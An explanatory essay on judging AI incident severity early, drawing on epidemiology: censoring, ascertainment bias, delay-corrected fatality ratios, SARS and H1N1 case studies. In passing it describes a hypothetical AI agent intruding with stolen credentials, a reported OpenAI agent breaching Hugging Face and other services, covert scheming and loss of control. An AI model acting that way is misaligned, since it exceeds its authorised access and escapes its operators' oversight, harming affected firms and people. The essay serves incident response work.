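# Judging the severity of an AI incident while it is still unfolding

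## What responders must judge, and why early evidence misleads

When an AI system fails, or someone misuses one, responders have to estimate how severe the incident is before most of the harm is visible. Investigators can sometimes quantify the severity months later, once they have recovered logs and counted victims, but responders need a working estimate within hours or days to choose between a quiet repair and an emergency shutdown. Epidemiologists face much the same problem at the start of an outbreak and have studied it for far longer, so much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

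In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a payroll company finds an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, running on a server where it should not be. It is nine on a Friday evening. The agent belongs to another firm, and the engineer's team confirms that it has used one stolen password. The company pays the wages of 200,000 people, and its head of security must decide that night whether to shut the service down.

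### Incident, hazard, near miss

Whether the payroll company has an "incident" yet depends on which definition it uses. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), separates incidents from hazards by whether harm has occurred. As worded in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. On Friday night nobody can point to a loss, so the payroll case is arguably still a hazard under this definition.

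Security staff would already call it an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, counts any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system without lawful authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also counts events that could have caused harm but did not, and it found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Legal definitions of a "serious incident" differ from both.

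The disagreement does less damage if a few words keep fixed meanings:

- A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. The payroll company's weak login page was a hazard last week.
- A near miss is an event that came close to serious harm before a safeguard or luck stopped it, as if the agent had reached the wage files and the server had happened to crash.
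- Realised harm is harm that has already happened, whether or not anyone has found it. Money that left an account at six o'clock is realised harm at nine, even if its owner is asleep.
- Potential harm is what the same event could still cause, or could have caused had it gone slightly differently.

Sorting real events this way is hard even with hindsight. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, uses a working definition of an incident that includes "near harm" as well as harm, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In one set of 100 classified entries from the database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

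Severity is how much harm an incident causes. It depends on how many people or systems are affected, how badly each is harmed, and how far the harm can be undone, all of which can vary independently. Exposing ten thousand wage slips affects many people but may harm each of them only slightly. Emptying someone's bank account harms that person badly, but a bank can refund the money. If the exposed files contain the home address of someone hiding from a violent partner, no one can undo the disclosure.

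### Harm done, harm to come, and whether the cause has stopped

To judge how bad an incident is, responders must ask how much harm it has already done, how much harm is still to come, and whether the cause is still operating. The payroll company could get a comforting answer to one of these questions and a terrible answer to another.

Suppose the agent copies bank details to a public website before its owner switches it off. The cause has stopped, but fraud may continue for months. Now suppose instead that the agent has copied nothing but is still running with a working password. It has done almost no harm so far, but this situation is more urgent because the company can still prevent nearly all of the damage. A severity grade based only on losses so far would wrongly rank the first situation higher.

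People most often blur these questions when they call an incident "contained". Nelson and colleagues define containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident", and cancelling the stolen password might achieve that. A stricter definition is more useful for judging severity. Under it, an incident is contained only when the cause can do no further harm and responders know every affected system and person. Cancelling the stolen password does not meet this definition if the agent also picked up a second one.

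AI adds a particular difficulty because the cause may exist in many copies. Another customer may be running the same model with the same instructions. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, notes that investigators often cannot determine which system was involved, how someone had modified it, or where else it is running. Until responders know where else it is running, stopping the agent on one server is weak evidence that the cause has stopped.

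### Four distortions in the first numbers

An outbreak shows how early figures can be wrong. Suppose a new virus infects 1,000 people. Only 100 feel ill enough to go to hospital, and doctors don't know about the rest. Of those 100, 20 will eventually die, while the 900 at home all recover. After two weeks, 5 patients have died, and a newspaper divides deaths by known cases and reports a fatality rate of 5%. The eventual rate is 20% among hospital patients, four times the reported figure, and 2% among everyone infected, less than half the reported figure.

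The newspaper's figure is too low for the hospital patients because most of the outcomes are not in yet, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. The underestimate is largest when an outbreak is growing fast, because a large share of the cases are then recent. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an outbreak that doubles every two weeks, with each death entering the records three weeks after the case. Simple division then understates the risk of death by a factor of about 2.8. Analysts met this problem in the 2003 SARS outbreak, which led to formulas for correcting it. The payroll company also lacks outcome data, but it has no such formula. Its count of frauds on Saturday morning will be near zero whether the agent copied ten records or all of them.

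For the infected population as a whole, 5 in 100 is too high, because the severe cases came to light first and most of the others were missed. This ascertainment bias makes the disease look deadlier and rarer than it is. Public records of AI harm have the same bias. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that covertly pursue aims of their own, points out that databases built from news stories favour incidents with measurable harm, such as death, over technical ones. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that these databases also favour acute events reported in English over slow, diffuse harm. On Friday night, the server where the engineer spotted the agent may be the one where its activity was most noticeable. As the search widens, the average damage per server will probably fall and the total will rise.

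Severity estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a case. Lipsitch and colleagues distinguish the risk of death among everyone infected from the risk among people with symptoms, and the same outbreak yields a different number for each. For the payroll company, a case could be any server the agent contacted, any it logged into, or any it copied from. Two teams with the same facts but different definitions could correctly report 50 affected servers and 3.

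Early evidence can also mislead because it lacks a denominator, meaning the number of cases, users, runs or miles among which the harmful events occurred. A report of "one stolen password confirmed" is fairly reassuring if responders checked 1,000 passwords, but not if they checked two. Without a denominator, a problem can look worse or better than it is. If complaints about a chatbot rise from 10 a month to 20 while its use grows from one million conversations to four million, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. If use shrinks instead, a steady count can hide a worsening product. Mengesha and colleagues describe raw incident counts as a mixture of how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. Responders can't tell from the count alone how much each factor contributes.

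Reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data, makes the most recent period look quieter than it was. Suppose 10 harmful events happen every day, and the response team hears about half of them the same day and the other half the next. On Wednesday evening, the team's chart shows 10 events for Monday, 10 for Tuesday and 5 for Wednesday, so harm appears to be falling when the rate hasn't changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI incident databases tend to file events by the date of the report, which can come days or months after the event. The paper adopts nowcasting, a method from epidemiology that uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come and adds them to the current count.

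Late reports and unfinished outcomes are easy to confuse. Lipsitch and colleagues treat them together because a death missing for either reason lowers the fatality figure. Responders benefit from distinguishing them, since faster reporting can reveal only harm that has already happened.

There is no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to cancel, and early on nobody knows how big each one is. Every method Lipsitch and colleagues review for correcting the bias toward severe cases needs another source of data to compare the known cases with the rest. For the payroll company, the nearest equivalent would be to examine some randomly chosen servers as well as the ones that look suspicious.

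### Who can see what

The evidence is also split among several parties. The agent's developer can see the instructions the agent received, the tools it used, and the commands it issued. The payroll company can see damage, such as altered files and missing money. A regulator sees only what the other two choose or are required to report.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows one invented incident from three such positions. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's supplier traces the behaviour to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs but no access to the model, so it can rule out some explanations and reach medium confidence. The regulator can show that the behaviour is systematic but cannot establish why,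 and the supplier has already updated the model by the time the regulator looks. The payroll company is in a worse position than the financial firm because it never deployed the agent and has only its own server records.

Some of this evidence also disappears quickly. The full text a model was working from is usually lost when the request ends, unless someone had already set up logging. Training data and model weights last, but the developer holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often the hardest for the first affected party to obtain.

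The developer's view is still incomplete. Its logs may show that the agent opened a file, but not whether the file held test data or the wages of 200,000 people. Paeth and colleagues warn that logs can cover too little and can be corrupted or destroyed. It would help if developers and the firms that deploy their models combined their data, but The Future Society reports that confidentiality terms typically keep them from seeing each other's. Regulators see even less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that incident reports could include redacted activity logs, with fuller ones available to investigators if a case merits it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has called for an independent investigative agency, arguing that some of the data may not be discernible when the report is filed.

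### What a clean search is worth

By midnight the payroll team has looked for other intrusions and found none, so it drafts a statement reporting "no evidence of further impact". Many readers will take this to mean that there was no further impact, which is a much stronger claim. How much stronger depends on detection sensitivity, the probability that a search finds an incident that is there.

If the agent got into a second system at 40 of 100 companies in this position, a hurried search that catches half of such intrusions finds 20 and misses 20. That leaves 80 companies with a clean result, and 20 of them, one in four, have an intruder they don't know about. A thorough search that catches nine in ten misses only 4, so 64 companies get a clean result and one in sixteen of those is wrong. A company that never searched can also truthfully report "no evidence", but its chance of a second intrusion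 is still 40 in 100.

So the statement is almost meaningless unless the team also says where it looked and what it could have found there. Nelson and colleagues say that determining an incident's magnitude is one of the most challenging parts of the response, and they warn that a superficial search can let an intrusion continue indefinitely on other targets. Abraham and colleagues apply the same caution in their scale for AI harms, where the lowest level, for harms with no recorded incidents, means "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". The known scope of real intrusions does grow. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its own agent, which had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had also breached other services (Moon, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*, 2026).

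### Two ways to be wrong

The head of security can over-react by shutting down a service that was never in danger, or under-react by leaving an endangered one running. Over-reaction does immediate, visible harm, such as late wages, angry clients and a lost weekend, but the harm is usually limited and most of it is reversible. Under-reaction does no harm at first, but the later harm may fall on people outside the company and has no obvious limit. Because of this delay, under-reaction is the easier mistake to drift into. Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), for example, that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

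Suppose, as rough figures, that a weekend's shutdown costs $1 million, a second intrusion left alone costs $20 million, and a shutdown would prevent that entire loss. Shutting down is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a second intrusion is above 1 in 20. That chance was 1 in 4 after the hurried search and 1 in 16 after the thorough one, so the company should shut down in either case, even though after the thorough search there is a 15 in 16 chance that the shutdown is unnecessary. The weak point in this reasoning is the $20 million, which is an early severity estimate and open to every distortion described above.

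Over-reaction can also do serious harm. Switching off a hospital's systems can injure patients, and a shutdown can erase the short-lived evidence needed to establish how far the agent got. Experts convened by The Future Society disagreed about precaution in general. Some argued for it because certain harms cascade and cannot be undone; others replied that precautionary duties are burdensome and speculative, and that critics will call them overreach. The argument for acting early is stronger when an AI system might escape its operators' control altogether, since containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* makes this point, but also finds no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response.

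Much of the dilemma comes from treating the choice as all or nothing. The NIST guidance distinguishes containment measures by how long they are meant to last, from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent change. The payroll company could cut its servers off from outside networks until morning, reset every password, copy the logs before they expire, and spend the night on the thorough search. If no wages are due before Monday, these steps would disrupt its business very little.

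## SARS in Hong Kong, 2003: correcting for deaths that have not happened yet

The newspaper's mistake in the invented outbreak has a real counterpart in Hong Kong's epidemic of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new and often fatal pneumonia. *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2005) reports that the city's first case was reported on 15 February 2003 and that the epidemic peaked on 27 March. That day's edition of the World Health Organization's *Cumulative Number of Reported Cases (SARS)* (2003), a table updated throughout the epidemic, lists 367 cases and 10 deaths in Hong Kong. Dividing deaths by cases gives 2.7%, but by July the same calculation gave 17%.

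| Table | Cases | Deaths | Recovered | Deaths ÷ cases | Deaths ÷ (deaths + recovered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 24 March | 260 | 10 | not given | 3.8% | – |
| WHO, 27 March | 367 | 10 | not given | 2.7% | – |
| WHO, 29 March | 470 | 10 | not given | 2.1% | – |
| WHO, 1 April | 685 | 16 | not given | 2.3% | – |
| WHO, 10 April | 998 | 30 | 154 | 3.0% | 16.3% |
| WHO, 17 April | 1,297 | 65 | 272 | 5.0% | 19.3% |
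| WHO, 24 April | 1,488 | 109 | 567 | 7.3% | 16.1% |
| WHO, 10 May | 1,674 | 212 | 1,035 | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| WHO, 22 May | 1,722 | 258 | 1,247 | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| WHO, 1 July | 1,755 | 298 | 1,429 | 17.0% | 17.3% |

The crude ratio rose eightfold from its low point in late March. Ghani and colleagues found that the risk of death increased slightly because later patients were older, but most of the rise occurred because patients already counted kept dying while fewer new cases appeared.

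Some people concluded that the virus was becoming deadlier. The Week's *SARS mutates* reported that the death rate had more than doubled, to 5.6%, alongside a statement from Chinese scientists that the virus was mutating. Dawn's *SARS death rate rising fast* (2003) reported that David Heymann, WHO's head of communicable diseases, told reporters on 25 April that a rise from 4% to 5 or 6% was normal and did not indicate a more virulent strain. He was right about the virus, but he attributed the rise to differences between populations and between national statistics, when it owed more to patients who had still been ill when the earlier rates were calculated.

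WHO raised its overall estimate of the SARS death rate to 14–15% on 7 May. Its worldwide counts that day still gave only 7.2% (CIDRAP News, *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward*, 2003). Taipei Times (2003) reported that WHO had held back the higher figures partly because the data had only just arrived and partly because it did not want to "panic the world" with rates that might prove too high. Yet *SARS death rate up to 43%* (Genome Biology, 2003) reports WHO's clinical coordinator as saying that the agency had always expected the rate to rise. WHO could have shared that expectation with readers by printing a rough multiplier beside each table.

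The worry about overestimates had some basis. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives a final worldwide fatality rate of 9.6%. The rate was that low because mainland China, which had two-thirds of the cases, recorded a rate of 7%, compared with 15% everywhere else combined.

### Deriving the multiplier

Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, reduced the missing deaths to a single factor. It applies to an outbreak growing exponentially, and it needs these quantities:

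- r is the growth rate per day. If cases double every d days, r = 0.693/d.
- π is the true risk that a confirmed case dies, which is what responders want to know.
- s is the number of days from first symptoms to death in a patient who dies, f(s) is the probability distribution of s, and T is its mean.
- C and D are the cases and deaths so far, and b = D/C is the crude ratio.

The derivation starts with a single day's deaths.

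1. If c people fall ill today, then c·e^(−rs) people fell ill s days ago, because the outbreak was smaller then.
2. A fraction π of those earlier patients will die, and a share f(s) of their deaths falls today. Adding up over every possible delay, today's deaths are π·c·∫e^(−rs) f(s) ds.
3. The integral is the average of e^(−rs) over fatal cases. Statisticians write the average of e^(xs) as M(x), the moment-generating function of the delay, so this integral is M(−r). Today's deaths are therefore π·c·M(−r).
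4. While growth is exponential, the same relation holds on every earlier day, and so it holds for the totals: D = π·C·M(−r).
5. Dividing by C gives b = π·u, where u = M(−r).

The factor u is the share of the eventual deaths among known patients that has already happened. To put a number on it, Nishiura and colleagues assumed an exponential delay, f(s) = (1/T)·e^(−s/T). The integral then becomes (1/T)/(r + 1/T), which simplifies to

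u = 1/(1 + rT).

The true risk is the crude ratio divided by u, or b(1 + rT).

Suppose cases double every 7 days, the mean delay is 17 days and the crude ratio is 2%. Then r is 0.099, rT is 1.68, and u is 1/2.68, or about 0.37. This means about 37% of the eventual deaths among the cases so far have happened, so the corrected risk is about 5.4%. If cases double every 21 days instead, r is 0.033, u is 0.64, and the same 2% corresponds to a risk of 3.1%.

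Successful control therefore makes the crude ratio rise. If quarantine slowed the first outbreak to the pace of the second, the ratio would climb from 2% toward 3.4% even though the disease had not changed, and the public would see the rise as bad news.

The corrected risk depends on the shape of the delay distribution as well as its mean. If every death came exactly 17 days after the first symptoms, u would be e^(−rT), or 0.19, and the corrected risk in the 7-day example would be 10.8% instead of the 5.4% given by the exponential curve. The factor of 2.8 from Lipsitch and colleagues comes from this fixed-delay version. The exponential curve makes the first day of illness the most likely day to die, which is unrealistic for a disease that usually kills after weeks. A humped curve with the same mean, a gamma distribution with shape 2, gives 6.8%.

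### How well it worked on Hong Kong

Nishiura and colleagues applied the formula to Hong Kong using only case and death counts from 19 March to 2 April, with a mean delay of 35.9 days. Their estimate for 27 March was 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.5 to 28.1. The final ratio was 17.2%, or 302 deaths among 1,755 cases. (WHO's final count of 299 includes only deaths attributed to SARS.)

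Thomas and Marks (2021), in *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, call the match "likely fortuitous". One of their objections is that nobody had the delay distribution in March, since the 35.9-day figure came from patients followed up to 28 April. That figure was also too high. With complete data, *The epidemiology of severe acute respiratory syndrome* put the mean time from onset to death at 23.7 days.

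WHO's counts allow a rough check on how much the assumed delay matters. Hong Kong's cases grew from 260 to 685 in the eight days to 1 April, so the daily growth rate r was about 0.12. Correcting the crude fatality rate of 2.7% on 27 March with an exponential delay averaging 35.9 days gives 15%. Using the better mean of 23.7 days gives only 11%, but also replacing the exponential with the humped curve gives 16%. The assumed delay was too long on average and put too many deaths in the first days of illness, and these two errors roughly cancelled. Even 11% would have been a much better guide to the final fatality rate than 2.7%.

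In the first days the corrected figure was too high and unstable. In the table, the multiplier from the first of those calculations, 5.3, gives 21% on 24 March and 11% on 29 March, although the death count stayed at 10. The multiplier also magnifies any error in the crude ratio. Nishiura and colleagues saw a similar early spike in influenza data from 2009 and suggested, among other causes, chance variation in a small number of deaths and a lower likelihood that the earliest cases had a confirmed diagnosis.

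A multiplier calculated in March also goes out of date once growth slows. Multiplying Hong Kong's crude ratio of 10 May by 5.3 would give an absurd 68%. The more general version of the method avoids this by weighting each case by the probability that a patient who was going to die would have died by now. The weight is almost zero for someone who fell ill yesterday and nearly one for someone who fell ill three months ago. *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time* gives the corrected risk as the number of deaths divided by the sum of these weights. Outbreak software still uses this method, including the package described in Epiverse-TRACE's *Calculating a static, delay-adjusted estimate of disease severity*. The package's documentation warns that using a single best guess for the delay makes the result look more certain than it is, and the same criticism applies to the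 Hong Kong interval.

Responders can't work out the delay between cases and deaths from the totals alone while growth is purely exponential. Thomas and Marks explain that shifting an exponential curve in time has the same effect as scaling it up or down. A very deadly disease that kills slowly can therefore produce the same counts as a milder one that kills quickly. Telling them apart requires following individual patients. The method Thomas and Marks used, which shifts the curve of cases until it lines up with the curve of deaths, gave reasonable estimates for Hong Kong only from 17 April, when growth had slowed.

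The mathematics is still useful when nobody has died. C recent cases carry about as much information as u·C cases whose outcomes are complete. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no deaths is (1 − p)^(uC), and setting that chance to 5% gives the highest risk still compatible with the data:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/(uC)).

By 21 April 2009, the United States had confirmed 42 cases of the new influenza, none of them fatal. Nishiura and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 21.2% on the fatality rate, so these cases alone could not rule out a disease as deadly as SARS. Counting all 42 patients as survivors would have given an upper bound of 6.9%.

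### Counting only the illnesses that have ended

A simpler approach ignores patients who are still ill and divides deaths by deaths plus recoveries. Galvani, Lei and Jewell (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, recommended it during the epidemic. In Hong Kong it would have given 16.3% on 10 April, when the crude ratio was 3.0%, and between 16% and 20% from then on.

The method works only if deaths and recoveries take about the same time. Suppose 100 people fall ill on the same day, 20 die on day 10 and the other 80 go home on day 30. For almost three weeks, every completed case is a death and the method gives a fatality rate of 100%. WHO's statement of 7 May warned of an overestimate for this reason (reproduced in U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, *U.N. Health Agency Puts Overall SARS Death Rate at 14-15 Percent*). Galvani and colleagues thought early Hong Kong data pointed to an underestimate.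 The complete Hong Kong data show 23.7 days to death and 26.5 to discharge, close enough for the method to work well. *A comparative epidemiologic analysis of SARS in Hong Kong, Beijing and Taiwan* gives medians of 24 and 36 days for Beijing, so the method would probably have overestimated fatality there.

Survival analysis uses data from patients who are still ill. For example, a patient still in hospital after five days is known to have survived those five days. Ghani and colleagues adapted the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to estimate survival when some outcomes are missing. For each day after admission, they took the patients still in hospital and calculated what share died that day and what share went home. Combining the daily shares gives h₀, the probability of dying within the longest stay observed so far, and h₁, the probability of recovering within that time. During an epidemic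 these add up to less than 1. If the remaining patients die and recover in the same proportion as the others, the fatality risk is h₀/(h₀ + h₁). Without that assumption, the risk lies between h₀ and 1 − h₁.

Ghani and colleagues then tested four methods on the Hong Kong records as they would have looked on seven dates. Final fatality in their sample was only 14.2%, mainly because they left out 124 people who had caught SARS while in hospital for something else. Their Kaplan–Meier estimate was too low in the first week of April, when 86% of outcomes were unknown, but became reasonable from 30 April, when fewer than 40% were. A parametric mixture model, which assumes that the times to death and recovery follow a particular mathematical curve, did well until 30 April and overestimated fatality afterwards. The simple ratio of deaths to completed cases was reasonably accurate on most dates, while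 the crude ratio did badly until late in the epidemic.

They recommend publishing the range from h₀ to 1 − h₁ when more than 60% of outcomes are unknown. This range reflects the uncertainty, but it stayed wide until very late, so it would have been little help to anyone making decisions in March.

### What the correction needs, and which AI harms could supply it

The correction requires a known delay from onset to death. From two deaths among 399 American influenza cases in 2009, Nishiura and colleagues estimated a corrected risk between 0.81% and 4.48%, depending on the delay they assumed. The simple factor also requires steady growth in cases, although the general version does not if responders know when each case began. Both versions require the risk of death to stay constant. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) shows that delay-corrected ratios can be badly biased when severity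 changes, and Goldwasser (2025) notes in *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution* that new treatments or variants can change it.

Finally, the definition of a case must stay the same. After 11 July 2003, Taiwan removed 325 cases from its SARS count. Laboratory information was insufficient or incomplete for 135 of them, and 101 of those patients had died. Taiwan's official fatality rate is 11%; including those 135 patients would raise it to 29%.

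Some AI harm could meet these conditions. Suppose the agent at the payroll company had altered wage calculations. Everyone is paid on a known date, the error is visible on the payslip, and the company can learn from past mistakes how quickly people complain. If 40% of complaints usually arrive within two days and the company has received 200 by then, it can expect about 500 in total. An AI system that misses tumours on scans might also qualify. The delay is much longer, but hospitals could estimate it from years of screening records. In either case, updating the model partway through could change the risk, as a new treatment does in an epidemic.

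Stolen data doesn't meet the conditions, because the thief chooses when to use it. Past thefts may suggest an average delay, but this thief can wait until the company stops monitoring the accounts, so the delay depends partly on the response. Counting only completed cases doesn't help either, since a stolen bank record never counts as recovered. If the agent took 10,000 records and a month passes without fraud, p_max still depends on u, the share of the eventual fraud that should have appeared by then. If the thief may be waiting, u could be zero, and the upper bound on the risk is then 100%.

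## Influenza in 2009 and COVID-19 in 2020: when the severe cases are found first

By 30 April 2009, Mexico had 97 laboratory-confirmed cases of a new influenza virus, H1N1, and seven of those patients had died. The crude fatality ratio was 7.2%, almost the same as Hong Kong's 7.3% for SARS on 24 April 2003. The SARS ratio later more than doubled, while the Mexican ratio fell to 1.8% within a month. In *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic*, Van Kerkhove and colleagues (2013) used blood tests from 19 countries to estimate how many people had caught H1N1, and put its fatality risk at about 0.02%.

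### Mexico's first weeks

The first reports came from hospitals. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2009) counted more than 854 pneumonia cases in Mexico City by 23 April, 59 of them fatal. A few days later ReliefWeb (2009), a UN humanitarian news service, carried a national count of suspected influenza cases with severe pneumonia, mostly in previously healthy young adults. The government closed schools in the capital on 24 April and across the country on 27 April. Counts of confirmed cases came later, first in *Outbreak of Swine-Origin Influenza A (H1N1) Virus Infection* (2009), a bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), then in WHO's *Influenza A (H1N1) virus* (2009) and its update of 7 May, and finally in CDC's *Novel Influenza A (H1N1) Virus Infection* (2009).

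| Date in 2009 | What counted as a case | Cases | Deaths | Deaths ÷ cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Pneumonia in Mexico City | 854 | 59 | 6.9% |
| 27 April | Suspected influenza with severe pneumonia | 1,324 | 84 | 6.3% |
| 30 April | Laboratory-confirmed H1N1 | 97 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 4 May | Laboratory-confirmed H1N1 | 590 | 25 | 4.2% |
| 7 May | Laboratory-confirmed H1N1 | 1,112 | 42 | 3.8% |
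| 29 May | Laboratory-confirmed H1N1 | 5,337 | 97 | 1.8% |

The early ratios were high because laboratories were mostly testing the sickest patients. Mexico's first definition of a suspected case required severe respiratory illness, so people with ordinary flu would rarely be counted. CDC warned in its April bulletin that many milder illnesses might have gone undetected. On 1 May Mexico extended the definition to anyone with fever and a cough or sore throat, and the national laboratory's workload grew from about 30 specimens a day to 900. In the month to 29 May, confirmed deaths rose 14-fold and confirmed cases 55-fold. Late deaths raised the ratio, as they had in Hong Kong, but the added milder cases lowered it by more.

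On 7 May the American counts were 642 cases and 2 deaths, a ratio of 0.3%, which was a twelfth of the Mexican ratio that day. Some of the gap may have reflected a real difference in the risk of death. *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death* suggests that lower use of antiviral drugs in Mexico could explain part of it. It also reports that 2% of confirmed patients and 14% of hospital patients in Mexico died, and attributes these high figures to surveillance that concentrated on severe illness.

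Mexico did have early evidence that the disease could be mild. In La Gloria, a community of 2,155 people, 616 fell ill between 5 March and 10 April, and CDC reports no severe cases or deaths among them. If all 616 had the new virus, the p_max formula from the SARS example gives an upper limit of 0.5% for the fatality risk. However, only four patients later tested positive for any kind of influenza, and one of those had the new virus. If the new virus caused a quarter of the illnesses, the upper limit rises to 1.9%. Four positive tests are too few to establish the share, but even 1.9% is well below 7%.

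Infections among travellers gave another way to estimate how many infections had been missed. Countries with flights from Mexico were watching arrivals closely, so dividing the number of infected passengers by the number of people who flew gave a rough infection rate for Mexico itself. By this estimate, about 23,000 people there had caught the virus by late April. The fatality ratio was then 0.4% if the virus caused all the suspected deaths, and 0.04% if it caused only the confirmed ones. *The emerging influenza pandemic* (Wilson and Baker, 2009) compared the 0.4% with its own estimates for developed countries in July, which ranged from 0.0004% to 0.06% across four methods.

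### Why the error is largest for a mild disease

Suppose 100,000 people catch a virus and 100 of them die, a risk of 0.1%. Health authorities find 80% of the deaths but only 5% of the people who recover. Their records contain 80 deaths and 4,995 recoveries, so the apparent risk is 80/5,075, or about 1.6%, sixteen times the true risk.

If authorities find a share d of the fatal cases and a share m of the nonfatal cases, the recorded odds of death (deaths per survivor) are d/m times the true odds. Here d/m is 0.80/0.05, or 16. When death is rare, odds and risk are nearly equal, so the recorded risk is also about 16 times the true risk.

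Only the ratio of d to m matters. Authorities who found 5% of the deaths and 5% of the recoveries would estimate the risk correctly, apart from chance. If they instead found every death but no more of the mild cases, the error would grow from sixteenfold to twentyfold. The exaggeration is smaller for a deadlier disease. If 20% of patients die, authorities who find 80% of the deaths and 5% of the recoveries record 16,000 deaths and 4,000 recoveries, and the apparent risk of 80% is only four times too high.

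The death count in these records is fairly accurate, at 80 instead of 100. But planners will overestimate deaths if they apply the inflated risk to a forecast of total infections. If they expect 50 million infections and multiply by 1.6%, they will prepare for nearly 800,000 deaths, when the true risk implies 50,000.

People who know about this bias may be too quick to use it to explain away any bad number. In Argentina in July 2009, the share of reported cases that ended in death rose from 2.2% to 5.9%. *An Analysis of 332 Fatalities Infected with Pandemic 2009 Influenza A (H1N1)* reports that people initially attributed the high mortality to the way cases were found, but worries remained that the disease was behaving differently there. A deadlier disease, less testing of mild cases, or a backlog of deaths could each raise the ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show the cause.

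Uneven detection also distorts judgments about whether a response is working. Lipsitch and colleagues construct an example in which 60% of patients admitted to hospital die, compared with 80% of those not admitted. The database includes 50% of deaths and 40% of recoveries among admitted patients, but 40% of deaths and only 5% of recoveries among the others. The recorded death rates are then 65% and 97%, which makes admission look more protective than it was. Other detection rates can make it look less protective. An AI company that compares incidents where it intervened with incidents where it didn't would face the same problem, since it probably keeps better records when it intervenes and hears about the other incidents mainly when they end badly.

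### The severity pyramid

Epidemiologists often picture the outcomes of an infection as a pyramid, with everyone infected at the base. Above them are the people who feel ill, then those who see a doctor, then those in hospital, and at the top those who die. Hospitals can count the upper levels, and household surveys can estimate the lower ones, but in 2009 no single source covered the whole pyramid for a large population.

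Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues (2009), in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*, therefore measured each step where the data were best and multiplied the results:

P(death | ill) = P(doctor | ill) × P(hospital | doctor) × P(death | hospital)

- CDC surveys suggested that 42–58% of people with flu-like illness saw a doctor.
- Milwaukee tested widely in the early weeks. By 20 May it had 788 confirmed cases, 25 of them in hospital.
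- New York City concentrated on severe illness. It recorded 996 hospital patients with the virus, of whom 44 died.

The estimates for these steps were about 51.5%, 3.1% and 4.3%, which multiply to 0.07%. Including another nine New Yorkers who died without being admitted raises the risk to about 0.08%.

Each level still had missing cases. Most hospital patients in New York had to test positive on a rapid test before they received the definitive one, and the rapid test caught between 20% and 71% of infections. Presanis and colleagues assumed that the city found about 90% of deaths, so the records must have missed a larger share of hospital patients than of deaths. Correcting for this lowers the risk of death in hospital from 4.3% to 2.7%. After similar adjustments at the other levels, they estimated that 0.048% of people with symptoms died, with a 95% interval from 0.026% to 0.096%.

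The share of Milwaukee's confirmed cases in hospital was steady at around 3% until 20 May, then jumped to 6–8% in the following weeks. Presanis and colleagues judged that the city had reduced its testing of mild cases, so they used only the earlier data for that step. Anyone who didn't know about the testing policy could have concluded that the virus had become twice as dangerous.

The multiplication assumes that a step measured in one city also applies in the other, which is doubtful if the patients differ. Of the Milwaukee patients who had seen a doctor, 60% were aged 5 to 17. The estimated fatality risk was 0.010% in that age group and 0.159% among adults under 65, so an outbreak that moved from schools into workplaces would become deadlier even if the virus did not change.

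Presanis and colleagues also made an estimate from a telephone survey in which about 12% of New Yorkers reported flu-like illness. Counting all of them as infected gave a fatality risk of 0.007%. This is probably too low, because many people report such symptoms even when there is little flu around. In a survey in autumn 2003, before significant influenza activity began, 20.8% of New Yorkers said they had been ill in the previous 30 days. Presanis and colleagues concluded that the true risk was probably between their two estimates. The later figure of 0.02% counts everyone infected, with or without symptoms. If half of them had symptoms, roughly as in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, it corresponds to 0.04% of people who felt ill, which is between the two estimates.

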